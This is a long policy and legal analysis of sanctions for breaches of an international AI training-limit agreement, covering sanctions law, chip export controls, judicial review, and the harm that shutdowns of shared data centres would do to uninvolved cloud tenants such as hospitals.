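A chief executive who approved a prohibited training run is an obvious target for sanctions, but a finance director who knew nothing about it is not. EU courts have required a real connection between the person sanctioned and the regime that the sanctions target. In *Tay Za* (2012), the Court of Justice annulled an asset freeze on the son of a Myanmar businessman because his family relationship alone did not link him sufficiently to the country's rulers. By the same logic, a job title alone might not justify sanctioning a junior manager at an AI company.

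Putting a manager on the US sanctions list does not freeze the company's assets unless the manager owns enough of the company. But Americans may not sign a contract with the manager, even if the manager is signing for a company that is not listed.

#### Knowing and unwitting suppliers

The United States already warns foreign companies that they may be added to the Entity List for training certain AI models for firms headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the policy statement, which covers models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement also warns that a supplier of chips or computing services may face penalties if it knows, "or has reason to know", of such training, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance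 Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence*.

"Reason to know" covers a provider that ignored obvious warnings. The November rule goes further, and WilmerHale reports that it presumes an exporter knows of a violation if a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers. The exporter can avoid this by refusing the sale, but a data centre bound by local privacy law may then lose its chips even though it has done nothing wrong.

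Some US rules do not require knowledge. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) describes how exporters are strictly liable for dealing with companies majority-owned by blacklisted parties. Ignorance may reduce the penalty but is not a complete defence. Treasury orders often allow the listing of anyone who "materially assisted" a target, without mentioning knowledge. EU sanctions regulations normally protect people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching a freeze.

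Officials can also surprise suppliers by changing how they interpret a rule. The Bureau now says that a 2023 rule already restricted exports of chips for some data centres whose main remote customer was Chinese. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this retroactive, because companies had seemed free to rent computing time to such customers. If the Parties to an AI agreement reinterpreted a training limit in this way, it would be hard to justify fining a supplier for conduct before the announcement, at least if the supplier had followed the earlier guidance.

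#### Developers with no part in the breach

A government can put a company on a sanctions list because of its industry. A US order of April 2021 allows the Treasury to list companies that operate in Russia's technology sector, whatever each has done. At the UN, a 2017 resolution banned North Korea's textile exports after a nuclear test, although textile workers had nothing to do with the test. After a forbidden training run, an order like the US one could cover every AI developer in the responsible State. Domestic law might allow this, but it would not make developers that took no part in the run answerable for it.

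### Ownership and control

A sanctioned developer could avoid an asset freeze by moving its money into another company. Governments prevent this by extending sanctions to companies that sanctioned persons own, but their definitions of ownership differ.

Under the US Treasury's test, the freeze automatically applies to any company in which listed persons together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. It therefore covers a joint venture in which two listed developers hold 30 and 20 percent, even if neither could run the venture alone. The same test applies at each step down a chain of ownership. If a listed developer owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the freeze covers both, though the developer's economic share of B is only 25 percent.

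Controlling a company does not by itself trigger an automatic US freeze. If the listed developer owns 40 percent of a cloud company and appoints most of its directors, Americans can still deal with the company unless the Treasury lists it separately. Under EU guidance, the same company would probably be frozen, because the EU considers control as well as ownership of about half a company. Control includes the power to appoint most of the board, use the company's assets or exercise a dominant influence over it.

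The EU test is harder to evade by transferring shares to a friendly investor, but it is also harder to apply, because a bank can find out who owns a company's shares more easily than who makes its decisions. A company may be able to rebut the EU presumption by showing that its money will not reach the listed owner, for example because independent trustees manage the owner's shares.

Neither test depends on what the owned company did. A subsidiary that sells hospital software may have had no part in the forbidden training run. Freezing its assets makes sense because it stops the parent from using them, but this reason no longer applies if the parent sells its stake to an independent buyer.

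#### The suspended Affiliates Rule

The Entity List traditionally did not cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties hold a stake of at least 50%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule follows the Treasury's approach of adding listed parties' stakes together and considering ownership, not control.

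The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 but applied for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it on 10 November 2025 after a trade truce with China, which in return suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it until 10 January 2027.

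As of December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is suspended and will return on 10 January 2027 unless the Bureau acts again. Until then, an exporter does not need a licence merely because a listed company owns half of its customer. The Treasury's ownership rule still applies, as do Commerce's controls on particular goods and uses.

### When chip controls cover a whole country

A government can restrict developers without accusing them of wrongdoing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. This could affect a medical software company in Hangzhou that rents the equivalent of 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian data centre to analyse scans. A data centre that already serves such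 a company has 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence, or it may face export restrictions.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of chip capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, while VOA puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. On the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the rule limits access to capacity, not the size of a training run, so it covers the Hangzhou company even if the company never trains a model.

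A Swedish company could rent the same chips for the same work without triggering this requirement, unless it was training or providing models for a company from a covered country (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The list of covered countries goes well beyond military rivals of the United States and includes Haiti, Lebanon and the Central African Republic (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The only exemption based on use is for systems that just recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

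#### Export policy and punishment

The rule may be lawful as export policy. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that the US statute limits export controls to national security and foreign policy purposes. The statute does not require officials to prove fault, and a foreign company has no general right to buy or rent American technology. The Bureau can therefore restrict the Hangzhou company because the Chinese army might benefit from the company's computing power, provided the rule is within the Bureau's statutory authority and consistent with US trade obligations.

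The same rule would be hard to justify as a penalty for a forbidden run by a different Chinese developer. The Hangzhou company did not carry out the run, pay for it or control those who did. A penalty for breach should give its target some way to comply, but the company could not end this one by obeying the training limit, because the rule depends on where the company is headquartered.

Sanctioning companies one at a time may be too slow. The United States added 154 Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2023 and 264 in 2024, according to CSIS, but unlisted companies can still pass chips to listed ones. This is a good reason to impose a temporary hold while inspectors trace the chips, but not to keep it on developers whose records and hardware the inspectors have cleared.

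CSIS argues that trading export controls for economic concessions makes allies doubt that the controls were imposed for security. The exchange of the Affiliates Rule for rare earths is an example. If a government lifted its chip controls after a breach in return for minerals, while the forbidden model was still in use, it would have difficulty arguing that the controls were meant to enforce the AI agreement.

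### Secondary sanctions

Once a government has listed the developer, it may threaten to penalise foreign companies that continue to serve that developer. A US order of December 2023, for example, allows the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the American banking system if they handle certain transactions for Russia's military industry. A similar order could make a foreign cloud company choose between serving the listed developer and keeping its American customers.

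States generally accept that a government may regulate conduct on its territory and by its nationals. Some also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that threatens their security or has substantial effects at home. If a cloud company in one foreign country serves a developer in another, its only link to the United States may be the claimed security threat. Critics therefore say that secondary sanctions impose one country's foreign policy on companies not subject to its laws.

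The United States can answer that it is only deciding who may use its own banks and markets. This argument is persuasive if the United States has not promised access, because refusing access is then retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. The argument is less persuasive when the United States freezes the foreign company's existing property or prosecutes conduct that took place wholly abroad.

AI chips may give the enforcing State a stronger link than a bank payment would. American chips used by a cloud company remain subject to export rules after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a later change of use can require a US licence, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export. But a government whose companies own the chips may reject this claim to control property on its territory. China's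 Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to VOA.

The EU objects to extraterritorial sanctions, yet it puts companies in third countries on its own sanctions list for helping Russia evade EU sanctions. An AI agreement could avoid much of this dispute between Parties if each consented in advance to penalties on its companies for knowingly serving a listed developer. Companies from non-parties could still object on jurisdictional grounds.

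### Blocking laws

Some governments forbid their companies to obey foreign sanctions. The EU Blocking Statute, adopted in 1996, prohibits EU companies from complying with certain US laws on Cuba and Iran. They can also sue for losses they suffer when those laws are applied. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to obey the US laws if complying with the Statute would seriously damage it.

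The Statute applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex, which do not include US controls on AI chips. A Dutch cloud company that stopped serving a developer because of those controls would not breach the Statute unless the EU added them to the annex. The company might still have to pay damages for breaking its contract with the developer.

*Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021) shows how the Statute can affect a service provider. Telekom Deutschland supplied phone and internet connections to the Hamburg branch of an Iranian State bank. After the United States reimposed sanctions on the bank in November 2018, Telekom cancelled the contracts early without giving a reason. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States.

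The EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies even if no US authority has ordered the company to act. A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed US law, the company must prove that it had another reason. If it cannot, a court can cancel the termination, unless this would be disproportionate given the company's likely losses. The court should also consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission.

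China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is broader. It forbids organisations and individuals to carry out foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations, and the victims can sue in Chinese courts. The government can also freeze the assets of people who helped to make or implement the measures. It can extend its response to their spouses and close relatives, which allows penalties based on family ties of the kind that the EU court rejected in *Tay Za*. The law makes the government's decisions final, so there is less opportunity to challenge these penalties.

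A licence from one government does not resolve the conflict for a compute provider facing incompatible Chinese and US laws if the other government treats accepting the licence as a violation. The Parties to an AI agreement could promise not to use blocking laws against sanctions approved by the agreement's council, while keeping those laws for other sanctions.

### Reasons, evidence and judicial review

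Sanctions need a fair listing procedure even when an international council has approved them. In October 2001, a UN committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. He had been given neither the evidence against him nor an effective way to challenge it.

In *Kadi I* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU's asset freeze as it applied to Kadi, but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU had argued that it had to carry out the Security Council's decision. The Court replied that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they implement a UN resolution. It did not claim the power to annul the resolution itself.

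The EU then gave Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons and kept him on its list. In *Kadi II* (2013), the Court held that a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". The authority must disclose its reasons and the evidence it relies on, and consider the person's reply. If the person contests the reasons, the authority must substantiate at least one that is sufficient to justify the listing. Several of the reasons given to Kadi were specific enough, but he denied them and the EU had not produced evidence to support them. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012.

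In *Al-Dulimi* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the right to a fair hearing. Switzerland had frozen the assets of Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom the Security Council identified as a former finance chief of Saddam Hussein's secret services, and of a company he managed. The Swiss courts checked that the names were on the UN list but refused to examine whether they belonged there. The European Court held that national courts must be able to check that a listing is not arbitrary, unless a Security Council resolution expressly excludes judicial review.

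Protection from arbitrariness is a lower standard than the full review required in *Kadi II*. A Swiss court might therefore accept a UN listing of an AI developer, while an EU court might reject it on the same evidence. Neither judgment would bind courts in the United States or China.

The UN has improved its procedures since Kadi's listing, but unevenly. An independent Ombudsperson examines removal requests from people on the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the person is removed after 60 days unless the whole committee disagrees or a member refers the case to the Security Council. People on other UN lists can apply only to a weaker office, the Focal Point for De-listing. An AI sanctions resolution would protect developers much better if it extended the Ombudsperson's powers to cover their cases.

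#### Classified evidence of a training run

A government might learn about a forbidden run from a spy or from software hidden in the developer's network. Disclosing this evidence could endanger the source or show the developer how to avoid detection. Under *Kadi II*, the authority can give the company a summary and show the secret material to the judges, who decide whether secrecy is justified and how much weight the evidence deserves when the company cannot answer it fully. The EU's General Court may rely on undisclosed security material under its rules of procedure if this is strictly necessary.

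The authority cannot keep the evidence from the judges as well. In *Fulmen* (2013), the EU had frozen the assets of an Iranian company for allegedly installing electrical equipment at the secret Fordow nuclear site. The EU said its evidence came from confidential sources and gave the court neither the evidence nor a summary. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the freeze. A supplier accused of wiring a hidden data centre would be in much the same position.

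A useful summary of the evidence would identify the site, the dates, the approximate number of chips and the calculation that puts the training run above the limit. The company could then respond with job logs or customer records. A statement that "intelligence indicates prohibited training" would not give the company any specific claims to answer.

Even good intelligence may leave the amount of training uncertain. Suppose analysts know that ten thousand H100s worked on one model for three days, but can only estimate that they ran at between 20 and 50 percent of their maximum speed. Using the maximum speed assumed earlier, the total is between 5.2 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so part of the range is below a limit of 10²⁴. To show clearly that this large run was forbidden, the authority would need the developer's logs, a witness or a better estimate of the speed.

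Classified evidence could therefore meet the *Kadi* standard if the company received a specific summary and the judges saw enough of the material to test it. The greatest practical difficulty may be that intelligence from the United States or China belongs to those governments, and a European government might not have permission to show it to a court. Evidence that inspectors collected under the AI agreement would be easier to use, provided the Parties agreed in advance that courts could see it.

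### Licences, wind-down periods and humanitarian exemptions

Governments can reduce the harm of a listing by authorising some dealings with the target. These licences can be specific to one applicant or general, covering everyone who meets the conditions. EU freezes usually allow authorities to release frozen money for basic needs, such as food and medical treatment, and for reasonable legal fees. Without money for lawyers, a developer could hardly use its right to challenge the listing.

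A wind-down period gives customers and suppliers time to end their dealings with a sanctioned company lawfully. In April 2018, the United States sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and the aluminium producer Rusal, which he controlled through its parent company, and then set a wind-down period. Aluminium prices rose sharply, and factory operators outside Russia feared losing supplies. The Treasury extended the deadline several times, then removed Rusal from the sanctions list in January 2019 after Deripaska gave up majority ownership of the parent company. Deripaska himself stayed on the list. An AI developer could similarly get a useful subsidiary removed from a sanctions list by giving up both ownership and control of it.

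A wind-down period should not allow a forbidden training run to continue, since even a week could let the developer finish. The government could stop the training immediately and still give lawful customers time to retrieve their data. The November chip rule allows two delays: the 90-day deadline for existing data centres and, under certain conditions, 30 days for shipments already on their way.

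A small developer with no part in a breach might go out of business while waiting for a licence to receive chips. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56 percent reported average licence review times above 180 days, and a third reported waits of more than 300 days. An agreement could set a short deadline for licence applications and allow an independent inspector to grant temporary permission.

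Security Council resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022, provides a wider humanitarian exemption, permitting payments, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid or basic human needs even if they would otherwise breach a UN asset freeze. The exemption covers UN bodies, certain humanitarian organisations and their partners. It does not lift UN trade bans or automatically apply to sanctions that a State or the EU imposes independently. However, the United States and the EU have added similar exemptions to many of their own programmes.

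If the Security Council imposed the freeze, an aid agency that used a listed provider's servers to distribute food could probably rely on the resolution. An ordinary hospital that rented the same servers might not qualify, even if its patients' lives depended on them. If not, it would need a separate licence, or a medical exemption that covered computing services as well as drugs and equipment.

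## Penalties on shared data centres and cloud customers

Whether that hospital needs a licence depends on how much of the data centre a penalty affects. A government that wants to end one developer's training run could have the provider stop that job, which would not affect the hospital, or force the whole site to close, which would cut the hospital off from its servers. The hospital's risk depends on what equipment it shares with the developer and how much the provider knows about its customers.

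### What tenants share

A typical AI server holds eight chips. A provider can rent out the whole server, a single chip or part of a chip, since an H100 chip can run up to seven separate workloads at once. Software keeps tenants on the same machine from reading one another's data. Developers of large models usually reserve whole clusters, in which a fast network joins thousands of chips. The developer in the opening case therefore probably does not share a chip with the hospital, but the two may share network switches, storage, power and cooling.

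They also share the management software that logs customers in, assigns their jobs and bills them. A fault in this software can affect customers far beyond one building. In October 2025 an error in the system that directs traffic to an Amazon database service in Northern Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites in several countries. A government that ordered a provider to disable its management software could therefore cut off customers whose data was far from the suspected chips.

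The provider knows who holds each account, how many chips the customer has reserved and how much data moves in and out. It does not normally know what the customer is computing, and some chips encrypt the work so that the provider cannot read it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers training difficult to identify from outside signs such as power use if a State is trying to hide it. The provider may not know all its users either. If the hospital buys its scan-reading service from a software company, the provider sees only the software company's account.

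### Where a government can intervene

The table runs roughly from the narrowest measure to the broadest.

| Measure | Who loses service | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a job | The customer running it | Which job belongs to the forbidden run |
| Close an account | The account holder and anyone who uses a service it runs there | Which accounts the developer controls, including through resellers |
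| Isolate a cluster | Tenants on that cluster that exchange data with the outside | Which machines the run uses |
| Limit links between chips | Tenants that train models or run large simulations | Which groups of chips have a lawful need for fast links |
| Power off a site | Every tenant without a working copy elsewhere | Which site hosts the run |
| Deny chips to the provider | New customers at first, then existing ones as chips fail | Which company runs the site |
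| Designate the provider | Potentially every customer at all its sites | Which company runs the site |

Broader measures require less information, so they are tempting when a government is in a hurry. A foreign government can also take them alone. An exporting government can deny chips or list a company under its own law, whereas stopping a job or isolating a cluster requires help from the provider or the host State. If the provider refuses to cooperate, its tenants may therefore suffer a broad measure because of a decision they had no part in.

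The MIRI draft contains the narrowest measure. Under Article IV, its technical body can order a pause in a training run, or a class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. This works for runs the developer has declared, but someone has to find a hidden run before it can be paused.

Closing an account is easier, but the provider should preserve the developer's records. The job logs may be the best evidence of how much training took place, and the developer may need them to defend itself. Suspending the account and copying the logs would be safer than deleting everything.

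Limiting the links between a data centre's chips could restrict large training runs while sparing many tenants. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while a finished model that answers questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such groups could still run a chatbot but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but not the tenants' code. The limit would still hurt a weather service whose simulations need thousands of connected chips, so it is not always less disruptive than closing one account.

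### Shutdown without a finding of fault

Article V of the MIRI draft gives each Party 120 days to bring every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links or work together over a network, so an owner could not avoid the rule by spreading them around a building. Private owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into someone else's building and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too onerous, because cloud customers already use chips remotely.

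Moving chips into shared data centres could matter more than the commentary suggests. A university with 40 chips in its basement depends only on its own equipment and power supply. Once the chips are in a shared site, a measure against another tenant could stop the university's work too. The commentary counts it as an advantage that consolidated chips are easier to monitor and disable, but consolidation also means that each shutdown could affect more bystanders.

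Article VII requires continuous checks on how chips at these sites are used. The technical body may choose inspectors, cameras, power measurements or reruns of declared jobs. It may also require devices that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if compliance "cannot be verified". Under paragraph 3, if the technical body concludes that current methods cannot give enough assurance, the hardware must be powered off, and inspectors must keep confirming that it is off.

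Either power can be used even if nobody has broken the agreement. If researchers discovered a way to fake the power readings that inspectors rely on, the technical body could conclude that it no longer had enough assurance, even if every tenant at the affected sites had obeyed every rule. The hospital would then lose its chips because an inspection method had failed. Cooling and power equipment also count as AI hardware, so the site might have to turn off equipment that serves ordinary servers.

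Paragraph 3 does not provide for notice, a time limit, a hearing or priority for essential services. Either the United States or China could veto a shutdown, because each member of the Executive Council may overrule the technical body. Tenants in other countries would have to rely on one of them to do so. Article VII lets inspectors use less intrusive methods at sites that matter to national security, but it makes no similar allowance for hospitals or payment systems.

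Supporters could reply that paragraph 3 is a safety rule and not a penalty. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, because they could not be confident that it was safe. They did not accuse the airlines of wrongdoing, and Boeing later compensated many of them. The comparison supports a power to shut down chips without proof of fault, at least if an undetected run could be catastrophic. It also supports compensating those harmed by a shutdown, which Article VII does not require.

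Article V of the draft would soften the effect. Under it, Parties are to aim to keep AI chips apart from other computers. This is meant to make inspection easier, but it would also put a hospital's ordinary records system in a different building from the suspected chips. However, the commentary treats this separation as optional. It also suggests that data centres can probably be shut down "without much collateral damage", but that remark is about whether to build them away from cities, and it is more convincing for people who live nearby than for customers.

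### Mutual off-switches and chip licences

Mutual off-switches and regularly renewed chip licences might deter a State from leaving the agreement, but they could also cut off tenants in that State. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes related mechanisms as part of a "pause button" for AI, including licences that chips can check offline, hardware limits on total training, and clusters that can be shut down remotely or that shut down automatically above a threshold.

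Chips with an off-switch keep running until someone acts to turn them off, so tenants keep their service while governments argue. Chips that need a licence stop unless someone acts to keep them running, so the same argument could cut tenants off. A licence is therefore the better safeguard if a government might stall, but an off-switch gives more protection to tenants such as hospitals.

The number of Parties that must approve a licence matters as much. Suppose that five Parties issue monthly approvals and each independently misses one deadline in a hundred through error or delay. If all five must approve, the chance that the chips stop at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. If any three approvals are enough, the chips stop only when three or more Parties miss the same deadline, which happens about once in 100,000 months. But an offender with two loyal allies could then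 keep its chips running. Real failures would also not be independent, since a diplomatic crisis might lead several Parties to withhold approval together.

The length of the licence creates another conflict. A 30-day licence would not stop a run that needs three days. A daily licence could, but every tenant would then need a new approval every day. Licences for a fixed amount of computation might work better, because a tenant that used its chips lightly could go much longer between renewals.

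Either design would protect bystanders only if it worked on small groups of chips and each tenant kept the same group. Then the Parties could withhold the developer's licence and renew the hospital's. If the management software moved jobs from chip to chip, withholding a licence would affect whoever was using those chips at the time. Either switch would also be a target for hackers, who could cause a worldwide outage if they stole the means to operate it.

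Governments cannot yet rely on such devices. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would control which other chips an AI chip could communicate with. The processor's casing might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but warned that most verification methods needed years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chip-based controls and still expected that a system able to withstand a capable State would take two to five years to develop.

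### Three cases of lost service

Providers have already cut off customers because of government measures. The three cases below are precedents only by analogy, because none involved a limit on AI training or the closure of a shared data centre.

#### Amsterdam Trade Bank

On 6 April 2022 the United States sanctioned Russia's Alfa-Bank and its Dutch subsidiary, Amsterdam Trade Bank. The United Kingdom had sanctioned Alfa-Bank in March. The EU had not frozen the Dutch bank's assets, but American companies could no longer serve it. Microsoft and other suppliers withdrew, and staff lost access to email and data the bank needed to operate.

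An Amsterdam court declared the bank bankrupt on 22 April, although by most accounts its assets covered its debts. The Dutch deposit guarantee scheme paid customers up to €100,000 each. In May, too late to save the bank, the US Treasury issued a general licence that helped the trustees wind up its affairs. According to Dutch press reports, the trustees had to sue Microsoft for access to data.

#### Nayara Energy

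Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in Gujarat, India, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of it. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's accounts, and employees lost access to Outlook email and Teams. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company.

Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU law and had cut off services Nayara had paid for. On 30 July, about eight days after the suspension, Microsoft's lawyers told the court that Microsoft had restored service. The case ended without a ruling on whether EU law had required the cut-off. Nayara recovered quickly because it could sue Microsoft in India. A tenant whose provider has no presence in its country may not have that option.

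#### Claude Fable 5

The third case involved an AI model and affected far more customers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, and it considered the weakness minor.

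The department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company that it needs a licence. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. It had not previously treated access to a model as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

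The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. According to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*, Anthropic also asked Amazon Web Services to withdraw the models in all regions, so customers who used them through Amazon lost access too.

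*USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026) reports that developers learned existing Fable 5 sessions would end in errors and new ones would run on another model. The effects could reach companies that had never chosen Fable 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) warns of interruptions at companies whose own tools called the model, especially if those tools switched to the newest version automatically.

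Service returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 by letter for listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The partners included US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to restore access from the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

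Most customers were therefore without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The harm could have been much worse, but the model had been on sale for only three days, Anthropic's other models still worked, and customers did not lose stored data. A hospital that lost both its chips and its records could not switch to a substitute as easily.

Together, the cases suggest that a provider will often cut off more than the law clearly requires. It faces heavy penalties for serving a prohibited customer but usually little liability for suspending a lawful one, because cloud contracts commonly allow suspension to comply with the law. A narrow order protects other customers only if the provider can carry it out without cutting them off too. Before issuing one, a government should ask how the provider will tell the target apart from other customers.

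### US rules on remote access and customer checks

The United States already regulates some shared data centres abroad through its November 2026 chip rule. The rule responds to a trade in rented chips that grew in the mid-2020s, when Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review.

The rule, in force as of December 2026, restricts chip supplies to data centres that serve large customers from China and other covered countries. One such customer can therefore make it harder for a provider to obtain chips for all its other customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule's threshold counts linked data centres together, along with access through intermediaries, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading a customer across several sites or using a reseller.

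An exporter without a licence must warn the buyer that serving a covered company in the future may require a licence. The exporter should also keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. Those checks should establish whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider licence applications case by case.

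Governments that tolerate evasion may also face consequences, which the Bureau says could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Any of these could affect providers that had checked their customers carefully. According to Holland & Knight, advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates now also need a licence, unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies.

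The legal basis for regulating remote access is still uncertain. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the Bureau's earlier advice on rented computing power to 2009 and finds that the new rule narrows that advice without entirely abandoning it. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "remote access" and that the Bureau had asked Congress to extend its powers. The bill the House passed in January will lapse unless the outgoing Congress enacts it. The rule may also change, since the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

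The rule does not create a general duty on cloud companies to identify their customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and requiring providers to report those that trained large AI models. The reporting proposal relied partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. A provider with no covered customers and no need for new American chips may therefore know little about its tenants beyond their payment details.

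An AI agreement would probably need a wider duty, because a forbidden run could come from a company in any country. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require sellers to check buyers of computing power and to verify where chips are after sale. These checks would help a provider close the right account, but would not show what the customer was computing.

### Safeguards for tenants

#### Separate clusters

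A provider could place customers that train large models in separate clusters, each with its own power supply, network and management accounts. It could then turn off one cluster without affecting the others. The MIRI draft already requires advance reports of training above 10²² FLOP, so an agreement could make the use of a separate cluster a condition of approving the training.

Separation costs money because spare chips in one cluster cannot easily serve customers in another. It also protects other customers mainly when the penalised project was declared, because a developer that hides its run among small jobs will be using the same ordinary clusters as they are. No arrangement inside the data centre protects customers if a government sanctions the provider itself.

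#### Notice and time to move

If a suspected run could finish within days, the provider can stop it at once and give notice of the shutdown only to the other tenants, as with a wind-down period. Storage can usually stay on while the AI chips are off, so there is seldom a good reason to lock tenants out of their own files.

Customers would still need time to move to another provider. A hospital with a petabyte of scans (a million gigabytes) would need about nine days to copy them over an uninterrupted connection of 10 gigabits a second. It would also have to find free chips elsewhere and test its software on them. EU law normally allows up to 30 days for switching cloud providers, which might be a sensible starting point for customers who had no part in a breach. A provider on a sanctions list would need a licence to keep serving them during that time.

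#### Continuity for essential services

Hospitals, banks and emergency services need protection before a shutdown begins, because even a short outage can do serious harm. In the Mythos 5 case, the exemption for critical infrastructure came two weeks after the order. An AI agreement could instead require providers to keep a list of essential tenants and the chips they use, and require inspectors to plan how to keep those chips on.

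Tenants can also prepare. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical computing services. Such a plan might have helped Amsterdam Trade Bank replace one supplier, but it would probably have helped much less with replacing all its American suppliers at once. A hospital could also keep its own cluster for urgent work, such as reading emergency scans, and rent the rest of its computing power. That cluster could be small enough to fall outside the MIRI draft's monitoring.

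#### Appeal and compensation

The fastest appeal would usually be to the authority that ordered the shutdown, if the agreement required it to answer within hours. A tenant should be able to ask for its own chips to be restored without relying on its government or proving the whole shutdown unlawful.

Compensation is harder to obtain, because a government that must pay for the chips it seizes may still owe nothing to a tenant, who does not own them. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a valuable contract to buy part of a steel company's output, but the government took the company's whole output for the year during the First World War. The US Supreme Court held that Omnia could not recover its loss, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A tenant whose provider lost its chips to an official order would be in a similar position.

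An agreement could therefore create a fund to pay tenants promptly, then recover the money from the developer if a violation had led to the shutdown. If the shutdown followed a failure of inspection methods, there would be no violator to recover the money from. The Parties should then bear the cost, because they chose the inspection system and benefit from its caution. Paying for idle chips would also give them a reason to restore service quickly.

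### Exemptions and hidden training runs

Opponents of exemptions fear that violators would use them to hide. A developer could set up a medical company, rent chips in its name and train part of a model on them, or divide the training run among many accounts. Scher and Thiergart take this danger seriously because advances in distributed training may allow several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each to carry out a large run together.

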